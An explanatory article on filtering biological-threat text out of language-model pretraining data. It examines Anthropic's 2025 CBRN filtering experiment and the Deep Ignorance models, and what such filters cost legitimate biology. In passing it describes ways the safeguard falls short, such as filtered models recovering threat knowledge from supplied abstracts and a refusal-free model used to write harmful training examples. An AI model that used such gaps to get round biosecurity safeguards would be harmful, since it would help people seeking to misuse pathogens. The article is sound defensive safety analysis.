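# What filtering biological threat data out of AI training costs in legitimate biology

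## How biological data is filtered out of training and what that can cost

Data filtering is the removal of chosen material from a language model's training text before training starts. Developers have long used it to remove duplicates and abusive content. Some now also remove documents that could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, so that the model never learns their contents. Much of the same literature serves people who design vaccines or run diagnostic laboratories, so a filter that works will probably also remove material that is useful to them. How much they lose depends on how the developer builds the filter and on what one counts as a loss.

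### What pretraining puts into a model

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Some knowledge of influenza improves predictions of the next word in a paper about influenza, so the weights gradually come to hold that knowledge without anyone selecting it, along with knowledge of whatever else the training text covers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

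The result is a base model, which can continue a text and do little else. Post-training covers the later stages that turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it on examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that turn out to be correct. They usually also teach it to refuse dangerous requests during post-training.

When a model refuses a question, it still has the knowledge needed to answer it. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that post-training mostly brings out capabilities the model already gained in pretraining, and that a capability is "extremely hard" to remove once a base model has it. Unlearning is further training meant to erase a chosen subject from a finished model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that unlearning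 usually leaves some of the hazardous knowledge in place or removes other abilities too. A network's knowledge of virology is not stored in one place, so it cannot simply be cut out. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*, it is hard to change a model's internal representations deeply with post-training methods, even where those methods change its behaviour.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a developer can handle a dual-use capability, meaning one with both peaceful and harmful uses. The developer can block its use with safety classifiers, remove it after pretraining, or keep it from developing during pretraining. Data filtering is a way to do the last of these.

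According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support such work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). Anthropic can do this because Claude runs under its control. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and alter, lack that control. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights at all. *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, O'Brien (2026), has since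 warned that filtering alone is not enough to make such a release safe.

### From corpus to filtered model

The developer first has to decide what the model should not know, which is called the forget domain. Everything that filtering should leave intact is the retain domain. There is no natural boundary between the two, so someone has to set one, usually by collecting example documents for each domain. O'Brien and colleagues worked from 24,453 scientific papers that biosecurity researchers had labelled as threat-related and 66,360 papers on general biology.

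Next, a program scores every document in the corpus for how likely it is to belong to the forget domain. Corpora contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the program has to be cheap to run. Chen and colleagues tried a large language model, found that it would be too expensive to run on the whole corpus, and used a much smaller one. O'Brien and colleagues first checked each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of those terms, which made up more than 90% of the corpus, passed without further review. A small classifier then gave each remaining document a score between 0 and 1.

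A diagram in the paper's conference version, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), shows how this pipeline handles three sentences. One about Albert Camus passes without going to the classifier. A reminder to cover your cough goes to the classifier because it mentions pathogens, and the classifier clears it. The opening of a text on how to create a pathogen also goes to the classifier and is removed because its score is too high.

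The developer chooses a threshold, and the filter removes everything that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text, and no setting removes only harmful text. Most filters remove whole documents, so one hazardous passage in a long review article means losing its harmless pages too.

Filtering shrinks the training corpus, so developers who want a fair comparison compensate for the lost text. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents so that the filtered corpus held as many examples as the unfiltered one. For one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues refilled the last part of training with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

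The developer then pretrains a model from scratch on the remaining data. A badly chosen threshold is hard to correct, because testing a different one means training another model.

### Precision and recall when the target is rare

A filter's performance is measured by recall, the share of forget-domain material it removes, and precision, the share of removed material that belongs to the forget domain. A filter that deletes the entire corpus has perfect recall but very low precision.

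In a hypothetical example, one classifier filters a corpus of 1,000 documents, 20 hazardous and 980 harmless, at two different thresholds.

| Threshold | Hazardous removed | Harmless removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 of 20 | 4 of 980 | 60% | 75% |
| Low | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 95% | 28% |

At the low threshold, the classifier removes 95% of the hazardous documents (19 of 20) and only 5% of the harmless ones (49 of 980). Most of what it removes is still harmless, because hazardous documents are so rare. On a corpus split evenly, with 500 of each, the same error rates would remove 475 hazardous documents and 25 harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will perform on web data.

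A developer might choose the low threshold because a model can learn a lot from the little data that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, still picked up basic French from the stray French phrases in them. A developer who fears the eight documents that slip through at the high threshold will accept losing some harmless ones, and O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

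On a test set in which a little over a third of the documents belonged to the forget domain, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. The target is much rarer in a real corpus, so precision there is probably lower. Used alone, the blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, roughly 34.5 million out of 410 million. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 cut the removals to 0.94%. If the classifier's verdicts at that threshold are treated as correct, which they only roughly are, about eight of every nine documents removed by the blocklist alone were harmless. The paper also tested the classifier at a far more cautious threshold of 0.0105. On the smaller, more scientific corpus used for the last part of training, that setting removed about 5% of documents, compared with 2% at 0.5.

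The harmless documents that a filter removes are also concentrated in fields close to the target, because classifiers make their mistakes on text that resembles it. Suppose that 60 of the 980 harmless documents in the invented corpus deal with ordinary virology and immunology, and that 40 of the 49 mistakes fall among them. The filter would have removed 5% of the harmless documents overall, but two thirds of those in virology and immunology and about 1% of the rest.

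### Four kinds of cost

A developer who reports that filtering cost little could be talking about any of four different things.

Most reports begin with the effect of filtering on general ability, such as prose, code, law and common sense. They often measure this with MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including biology, medical genetics and virology. Losses in general ability are likely to be small, because a biological filter that works even moderately well removes very little of the text from which a model learns subjects like contract law.

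Adjacent knowledge is the part of the retain domain closest to the forget domain, such as general virology, immunology and molecular biology. Most mistaken removals happen here, and Chen and colleagues identify chemistry and biology as the fields most harmed by over-aggressive filtering. How much the model loses depends on the filter and on how often the information is repeated. Thousands of documents explain how antibodies bind to a virus, so a model can learn this from the ones that remain, but it can miss a detail that appears in only three specialist papers if the filter removes them.

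Scientists who build viral vectors for gene therapy, or who grow a pathogen to test a drug against it, may work every day inside the filtered field, or forget domain. Developers commonly test whether a filter has worked with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions written by experts. It is a proxy benchmark, meaning that it tests publishable knowledge thought to go along with dangerous ability, not the ability itself. Developers count a low score as a success, but the same score may mean that the model is less useful to the gene-therapy scientist. WMDP-Bio and MMLU together cannot show how much of the fall is protection and how much is damage to legitimate work, because both effects lower the same WMDP-Bio score.

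A filtered model can therefore lose little general ability but much of its expert knowledge of virology. This loss is easy to miss in an average score. If a filter lowered a model's virology score by 20 points and left the other 56 MMLU subjects unchanged, an average that weights the subjects equally would drop by about a third of a point, which a reader would reasonably take for noise.

Developers can reduce this loss for some users. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. Vetted virologists would then lose little, while the developer would pay for some extra training and vetting. Students and unvetted laboratories would still get the filtered model.

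Filtering also uses compute and removes training data. The extra compute seems minor. O'Brien and colleagues put the compute for their most demanding filter, including the work of building it, at 0.83% of that used to train the model. That share should fall for larger models, because the compute needed to score a corpus depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model trained on it. The effect of losing data is harder to measure. Good scientific text is scarcer than ordinary web pages and harder to replace, so a developer who removes a lot of it must find more, repeat what is left, or accept a corpus with less science in it.

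### The unfiltered baseline

Apart from the expense of scoring documents, each of these drawbacks is a difference between the filtered model and the model the developer would have had without the filter. A filtered model's score of 45% on a biology exam shows a large loss if the unfiltered model would have scored 60%, but no loss if it would also have scored 45%. Another company's model cannot serve as the comparison because it differs in size, corpus and training method, any of which could explain the gap. The comparison requires an unfiltered baseline, a model that the same people trained in the same way with nothing removed from the corpus. *Deep Ignorance*, the shorter account of the paper posted by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, explains that its models share every setting except the data, so a difference in their scores can count as an effect of filtering.

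The filtered and unfiltered models should also train on the same amount of text. Training on 8% less text of every kind might make a model slightly worse at everything, regardless of whether pathogen data was removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by letting the filtered ones go slightly beyond one full pass through the corpus. The choice of replacement text matters as well. If two developers remove the same documents, the one who replaces them with approved biology papers will probably preserve more of the model's knowledge of related biology than the one who uses ordinary web pages. The replacement text may even help the filtered model score higher than the unfiltered one on some tests, which would not mean that removing biology had improved it.

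The unfiltered baseline model also has to perform well enough for a drop to be measurable. Rathi and Radford tried question-answering tests on their smaller models but abandoned the tests because even the unfiltered models did too badly for filtering to make a visible difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained their baseline only until it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. A comparison with this baseline can't show how filtering would affect expertise above that level.

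For the largest models, the obstacle to training a matched baseline is money. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A matched baseline would add much of that cost again, for a model the developer doesn't plan to release. EleutherAI observed that the companies that said they filtered their data had not described their methods, how much they removed, or the measured effect on their models' capabilities.

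## Anthropic's 2025 experiment with CBRN data

Anthropic is a partial exception. In August 2025 its researchers, Chen and colleagues, reported filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of a pretraining corpus and training models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of threat knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% reduction, and they found no significant drop on any test of harmless abilities. People often cite this result first when they argue that filtering does little harm to legitimate abilities, but it supports only a narrower version of that claim.

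### Five ways to recognise a dangerous document

Chen and colleagues tried five approaches to scoring documents, some of them in more than one version.

| Approach | How it scores a document | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model, trained further on labelled examples, judges whether the text is harmful | Moderate |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, checks the text against written rules | Very high |
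| Holdout loss | Two versions of a model predict the text, one of them primed with harmful documents, and the program compares their errors | Very high |
| FastText | A simple statistical model weighs the words and word pairs in the text | Orders of magnitude below the small language model |
| Named-entity matching | A program measures how densely the text mentions names from a CBRN list | Lowest |

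The "constitution" behind the first two is a written statement of acceptable and unacceptable content. Holdout loss instead compares how well two models predict a document. If the model primed with harmful text predicts it much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful text.

The team needed documents already known to be harmful or harmless to compare the classifiers, but had none, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, without the usual training to refuse, wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, which includes WMDP-Bio.

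They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 reaches 1 only when precision and recall are both perfect, and it is low if either is low. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The team left named-entity matching out of this comparison because they designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful text.

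The researchers used the small fine-tuned model to scan the data because the prompted classifier was expensive to run. They read samples of what the model flagged and found that these matched what they meant to remove. This check gives some reassurance about precision but can't measure recall, because the harmful documents a classifier misses are not among those it flags.

### The best scorer made a worse filter

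Chen and colleagues then built three filters and pretrained models on the output of each. The first used the fine-tuned classifier alone. The second added named-entity matching in parallel, which didn't consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing the listed names. The third combined the fine-tuned classifier with the prompted one in two steps and failed, since the resulting models did slightly better on the threat questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

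Chen and colleagues found this "somewhat surprising", since the prompted classifier had the highest F1. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, which seems plausible. Each synthetic document was Claude's answer to an exam question and was labelled according to the question's source. A web corpus holds patents, safety regulations, news reports, lecture notes and review articles with two worrying paragraphs in forty pages. A classifier can separate the synthetic documents almost perfectly and still do badly on a web corpus. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples.

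The two-step design may also have played a part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presumably received only the documents that the small classifier had flagged, so it could return documents to the corpus but not remove more. Anthropic uses a similar sequence to screen conversations with its deployed models, where a classifier that needs little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one that needs more. The second step there keeps harmless users from being refused, but in a data filter it adds every harmful document it wrongly clears to the training text.

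This would explain a weak filter, but not why the threat score was slightly higher than the unfiltered baseline's, which may just be noise. Whatever the cause, the filter's F1 score on synthetic documents was a poor guide to its effect on a model, and measuring that effect required training the model.

### What the paired models had to do

The team trained models in pairs, one on the unfiltered corpus and one on a filtered corpus with the same number of examples. They describe the models as "medium" in size but give no parameter count. They also don't report what share of the corpus the filter removed, so nobody can compare its severity directly with that of other filters.

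Chen and colleagues tested threat knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides the questions into biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so two of the four CBRN categories were filtered without a matching test. Chen and colleagues also report only a single CBRN score, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from biology.

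They chose five tests of harmless ability. The most informative is the set of chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, which they call "natural science", because it tests knowledge close to what was filtered out. The others are the whole of MMLU, mathematics, code and prose. On multiple-choice questions they measured accuracy after showing the model a few solved examples. On code and prose they measured perplexity, a form of loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were picking among five equally likely options.

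### How 2.9 points became 33%

Chen and colleagues count only the margin above the 25% that guessing gives, and divide the filtered model's margin by the unfiltered model's:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25)

For the threat questions, this gives (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67. The filtered model kept about two thirds of the baseline's margin over guessing, and the third it lost is the 33% figure.

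Subtracting chance is right, because otherwise the fall from 33.7% to 30.8% would look like a loss of 9%, as if guessing would score zero. But the baseline is only 8.7 points above chance, so each point of accuracy is more than 11% of that margin, and small changes look large.

If, for every question, a model had either learned the answer or picked one at random, the unfiltered model would have learned about 12 answers out of 100 and the filtered model about 8. Real models have partial knowledge, so this is only a rough picture, but it conveys the scale of the effect better than "33%" does.

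Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for both accuracies without explaining where it comes from. If it is one standard error on each, and the two errors are independent, the relative reduction is roughly 28% to 39%. The ±0.4 probably doesn't include the variation that comes from which questions were chosen for the test. WMDP has well over a thousand biology questions and about 400 on chemistry, and with that many questions a score near one third has a sampling error of about one point. Some of this error cancels out because both models answered the same questions. The drop is probably real, but its size is only approximately a third.

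The same formula applies to the harmless multiple-choice tests, where it can make an equal loss look much smaller. For code and prose, which have no guessing rate, Chen and colleagues use another formula:

relative score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

In both cases, 1 means no change, and a score above 1 means the filtered model did better. Only the first row below comes from the experiment. The others are hypothetical examples that show how the scale works.

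| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat questions (reported) | 33.7% | 30.8% | 0.67 |
| Science exam, weaker baseline (invented) | 45.0% | 42.1% | 0.86 |
| Science exam, stronger baseline (invented) | 65.0% | 62.1% | 0.93 |
| Code perplexity (invented) | 5.00 | 5.15 | 0.97 |

The same 2.9-point drop removes a third of the margin in the first row and 7% in the third. The formula is sound, because 2.9 points is a smaller share of the stronger model's knowledge. But a harmless test with a high baseline can lose as many correct answers as the threat test and still end up close to 1. Ruling that out would require the raw accuracies for natural science, and Chen and colleagues quote before-and-after accuracies only for the threat questions.

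The perplexity scores are on a different scale from the multiple-choice scores. A multiple-choice score reaches zero when the model is reduced to guessing, but a perplexity score reaches zero when perplexity doubles, and a model with doubled perplexity may still write passable English. A relative score of 0.97 on code, which is measured by perplexity, is therefore not the same size of loss as 0.97 on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

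### Moving the threshold

The 33% figure comes from a single threshold, 0.939. The team trained models at several thresholds and plotted each model as a point, with its relative score on a harmless test on the horizontal axis and its relative score on the threat questions on the vertical axis. An ideal filter would produce a point at 1 on the horizontal axis and low on the vertical axis. As the threshold falls and the filter removes more data, the points should move down. If they also move left, filtering is lowering scores on the harmless test too.

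Filtering lowers scores on natural science first, so Chen and colleagues used those scores to choose among their three filters. A document about how nerve cells respond to a toxin, for instance, shares much of its vocabulary with one about using the toxin.

For the filter they chose, however, Anthropic's researchers list natural science among the four tests of harmless capabilities that filtering does not seem to hurt. The damage presumably appeared with the other filters or at the harshest settings. There seems to be a range of thresholds, including 0.939, at which a developer can remove some threat knowledge without a visible decline in textbook science. A developer who wants a stronger filter would need to know how far that range extends, which would require results at stricter thresholds.

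Mathematics was the only subject in which filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. If removing CBRN text damaged mathematical ability, the damage should grow as the filter removes more, so this variation is most likely noise from one training run to the next. Noise of this kind could also hide a real but modest loss in another subject.

The reported scores are also subject to a selection effect. The team used the threat and natural science questions to choose the filter and then a threshold at which the results looked good, and reported scores on the same questions. The best of several noisy results tends to be partly lucky. A new pair of models at 0.939, or a second set of questions, might well show a somewhat smaller benefit or a somewhat larger loss in natural science performance. This doesn't suggest that the effect would vanish, but it is a reason not to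 rely on the exact number.

### What "no significant drop" supports

The natural science result is evidence that the filter was selective. If the filter had made the model worse at anything involving molecules, scores on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions should have fallen along with scores on the threat questions, but there was no detectable drop. A light filter can lower a model's WMDP score while leaving its performance on school and college science roughly unchanged.

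"No significant drop" means that any loss was too small for these tests to distinguish from noise, not that there was no loss. Small exams can't reliably detect small losses. Chen and colleagues write in one place that filtering improves safety "without severely compromising usefulness", but in another they leave out "severely". Their data support only the version that includes it.

A larger problem is that the baseline model scored only 33.7% without filtering, so it had almost no expertise, dangerous or useful, for a filter to remove. In 2024, Li and colleagues had already tested an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, which got about 65% on the biology questions and about 45% on the chemistry ones. The two teams prompted their models differently, but that is unlikely to account for the gap. By the same know-or-guess arithmetic as before, the open model could answer more than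 half of the biology questions without guessing. A filter that removes a third of a small amount of knowledge might remove a larger or smaller share from a model like that. The experiment doesn't show which, or what would happen in a far larger model.

At the threshold where the harmless scores held up, the filter left two thirds of the model's margin over guessing on threat questions. The small loss in harmless knowledge therefore came from removing only some threat knowledge, and it does not show how much a thorough filter would remove. A developer who wanted to bring the threat score down to 25% would need a better classifier or a lower threshold, and lowering the threshold puts the model's knowledge of natural science at risk.

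Anthropic has since been less enthusiastic about filtering. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* refers back to the experiment and calls filtering "a blunt instrument", mainly because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a company that wants a second version for vetted virologists has to pay for a second pretraining run. The post also raises the possibility that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. If so, the trade-off curve for a more knowledgeable model could bend left much earlier, because more of its knowledge would be useful for both harmful and harmless work.

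The experiment did not test expert biology, where a loss of legitimate capability would show up. Anthropic did use such tests on Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. They included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written laboratory questions that include images, as well as questions about laboratory protocols and tasks in engineering harmless biological systems. But the models in the filtering experiment were much less capable than Opus 4. The baseline scored only 33.7% on WMDP, so the filtered and unfiltered models would probably both have scored too close to guessing on those tests for any difference to show.

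## The Deep Ignorance models of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic's baseline model had too little biology knowledge to lose much of it. A second experiment, from August 2025, used a baseline with more of that knowledge and removed a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI or the AI Security Institute, wanted to build open-weight models that would still lack knowledge of biological threats after someone trained them on the subject. Their filtered models resisted such training far better than models with other safeguards. The study, *Deep Ignorance*, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It provides unusually good evidence on how much legitimate biology knowledge filtering removes, because the team released its models and a long appendix of scores.

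### One baseline and five filters

The models all have the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) each. The team trained them first on 500 billion tokens of English web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of better material in a stage called annealing. Half of the annealing data was more web pages, 23% was scientific papers, and the rest was mostly instruction-following examples, Wikipedia and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. The team included a lot of science in this stage so that the baseline would score high enough on WMDP-Bio for a drop to show.

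The filters are built from a keyword blocklist and a classifier that reviews the documents the blocklist flags. The Strong Filter skips the classifier and removes every document containing two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The Weak Filter treats the pretraining corpus the same way and uses the classifier only for annealing, where it removes 4.96% of documents. Its name is a little misleading, since the two models train on the same corpus for the first 500 billion of their 550 billion tokens.

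The team trained three other filtered models. It applied the classifier to both the pretraining and annealing data for the first, and only to the pretraining data for the second. For the third, it applied the classifier to both at a much more lenient threshold, which removed 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents.

### Repairing the threat test

Test-takers can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without reading them, which affects how to interpret all of the results. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed independently at random. The team set those 405 questions aside and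 kept the other 868 as a version without shortcuts.

It also built a version without answer options. The model receives only the question, and a program calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. Long answers would lose out if the program simply multiplied the probabilities of their tokens, so it averages over the length n of the answer:

score(answer) = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

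The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model never gets the options together, so it can't rule any out by comparison. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense without their options, such as those with "both A and D" as an answer, which left 1,076.

How thorough the filter appears to be depends on the version of the test. Guessing would give 25%. The baseline scored 53% and the Strong Filter model 40% on the full test, 43% and 35% on the questions without shortcuts, and 36% and 24% without answer options. The filter therefore removed a bit under half of the baseline's margin over guessing on the first two versions and all of it on the third.

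The truth is probably somewhere in between. A model with a vague idea of the subject can reject an implausible option but may not know enough to make the right answer the most probable continuation. The version without options is hard for any model of this size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open-weight model from Meta, scored 72% on the full test and 46% without options. A score at the level of guessing therefore means that the knowledge is too weak to show up in this format, but some of it may still be there.

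The team corrected only the threat test, WMDP-Bio. MMLU kept its visible answer options and any shortcuts it contains. If visible options can hide part of a filtered model's loss on WMDP-Bio, they can presumably do the same on a biology exam. A nearly unchanged MMLU score is therefore weaker evidence that filtering left legitimate biology knowledge intact than the same result without options would have been.

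O'Brien and colleagues ruled out another explanation for the lower threat scores, that the filtered models had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They trained the baseline and the Weak Filter model on about 99,000 more documents containing such questions. Both models gained about two points on the threat questions that had no shortcuts, so the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points.

### What happened to the scores

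Besides MMLU, the team used three tests of general language ability. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it chooses a sensible continuation of an everyday scene. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline's release page, lists scores for the baseline and all five filtered models. All figures below are percentages.

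| Model | WMDP-Bio, no shortcuts | WMDP-Bio, no options | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 |
| Strong Filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 |
| Weak Filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 78.35 | 51.81 | 55.41 |
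| Classifier in pretraining only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 77.20 | 48.86 | 55.67 |
| Lenient classifier in both stages | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 | 77.04 | 46.85 | 55.29 |

The Weak Filter model seems to have slightly better general ability than the baseline, averaging 57.88% over the last four columns against 56.05%. Nearly all of that difference comes from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which is a very unstable test here. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% before annealing to 47% afterwards, with no filter involved, so the seven-point gain is weak evidence about the effect of filtering.

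On MMLU, which is more informative, all five filtered models scored below the baseline, by 1.1 points on average. This is only weak evidence that filtering lowers scores, because the baseline would score highest of the six models about one time in six even if filtering had no effect. The losses also don't grow with the amount of text removed. The model trained with the lenient filter lost 0.8 points and the Weak Filter model lost 0.1, although the lenient filter removed only about a ninth as many pretraining documents.

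The baseline's own score is also somewhat noisy. In the check on multiple-choice practice, O'Brien and colleagues give the baseline's MMLU score before the extra training as 45.70%, not 44.92%, and don't explain the difference. Against the higher figure, the Weak Filter loses about one point instead of almost nothing. The paper reports only one training run per filter, so it's unknown how much the scores would vary between runs on identical data.

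The Strong Filter's drop of 1.71 points is the second largest in the table, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge "slight regressions in MMLU" for it in their shorter account. Lost biology knowledge can't explain the whole drop, because only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biology, virology or medical genetics. If the subjects count equally, those four would have to fall by about 24 points on average (1.71 × 57 / 4) to cause it, which would leave a model of this ability close to guessing. Either the loss extends to other subjects or much of it is noise.

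By the same arithmetic, a ten-point fall in each of the four subjects would lower the overall MMLU score by only 0.7 points, slightly less than the gap between the team's two scores for the same baseline.

### About 30 million harmless documents

The blocklist had a precision of 44% on a test set rich in threat-related documents. If its precision were the same on the pretraining corpus, 56% of the removed documents, or 4.7% of the corpus, would have been harmless.

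The appendix allows a better estimate. To train the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model, label about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. It judged 8,538 of them to be threat-related, which is 11%. If that share holds for everything the blocklist removed, the calculation is:

8.42% × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 7.5% of pretraining documents

Filtering removed around 30 million harmless documents out of 410 million, along with about 4 million that belonged to the forget domain. The team instructed Llama to label borderline texts as threat-related, so the true share of harmless text may be higher. They did not measure precision or recall on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work.

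The figures for biology papers are more worrying than the average. On the labelled papers and their rewritten versions in the test set, the blocklist had a precision of 58% and a recall of 98%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 6,900 of the 12,900 harmless documents, or 53%. Most of these were general biology papers, from a collection whose compilers had already used keywords to exclude the topics of the threat test. Filtering with the blocklist alone may therefore discard around half of the full-length papers in ordinary biology. Abstracts should be flagged less often because they have room for fewer listed terms, and most of the scientific documents in the annealing data seem to be about the length of an abstract.

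The list catches so much because its terms did not have to be specific to threats. Llama extracted them from threat-related papers, and a term could stay on the list if at least 40% of its occurrences were in such papers, so up to 60% could be in ordinary biology. A published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and the names of two enzymes that students use to copy and join pieces of DNA. Mentioning both enzymes would be enough to get a teaching protocol removed.

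The classifier reduces these mistakes but still makes many. O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen documents from each source that the Weak Filter had removed from the annealing data, after the classifier had reviewed them. Some are of no consequence for biology:

- a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19
- an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
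- a programmer's question about protecting software from copying
- a translation exercise that mentions drought monitoring

The classifier was trained only on English text, which may be why it made errors on translations. On web pages, it often made errors on pandemic news.

Losing the basketball page won't harm anyone's research, but other documents in the sample are ordinary medicine: a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a report on immune cells in lung transplant rejection, and an explanation of why doctors combine antibiotics. The team says the scientific papers it lost were commonly about biomedicine, public health, or virology. It calls its false-positive rates high, but a sample of two documents per source is too small to estimate them.

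Long harmless documents are more likely to be wrongly removed than short ones, because the classifier reads a text in chunks and removes all of it if any chunk scores above the threshold. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless chunks, a one-chunk abstract would have a 2% chance of removal, while a ten-chunk review article would have a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The real error rate per chunk is unknown. Losing long reviews matters because a model could learn from them how the findings of a field fit together.

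### Replacement text and computing costs

In pretraining, a partial second pass through the filtered corpus replaced the removed tokens, so the models trained on a repeated page, usually on another subject, in place of a removed immunology paper. In annealing, the Weak Filter's replacements were closer in subject to the removed documents because they came from documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

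This may explain the one regular pattern in the MMLU scores. Models scored higher both times the team used the classifier in annealing instead of the blocklist alone, with 44.82% against 43.21% after one pretraining filter and 43.91% against 43.16% after the other. Two comparisons are not many, but the pattern is plausible because annealing is the stage with the most science in its data. The Weak Filter's loss is tiny because it removes biology and then puts some back, so a developer who only removes biology may lose more.

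O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering added 0.83% to compute for the model with the classifier in both stages. The Weak Filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went on rewriting scientific papers as lectures, articles and exams, so that the classifier could learn to recognise the same content in other forms. Scanning the documents added only about 0.25%.

These percentages count arithmetic operations, and filtering's share is larger when measured in machine time. The filtering run used 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours it took to train one model. The share is larger presumably because the chips were idle for much of the filtering run. The added time is still modest, since one filtering run can serve several models.

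### The open-book test

A scientist who works on a filtered subject could supply the knowledge missing from the model by giving it the relevant paper. O'Brien and colleagues ran a relevant test, though they designed it to find weaknesses in the safeguard. They took 1,000 abstracts of threat-related papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested each model once without the abstracts and once with them.

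O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were close to guessing without the abstracts but did nearly as well as the baseline when given them.

This is encouraging for legitimate users, because filtering removed facts but the models could still find the answer in a technical paragraph on a subject they had barely seen in training. The team suggests that a company running a model on its own servers could offer a library of dual-use papers to trusted users only. Many assistants can also search for papers, so the user doesn't have to supply them. The ability to find answers in supplied text also helps malicious users, so the team counts the result as a limitation for open-weight models.

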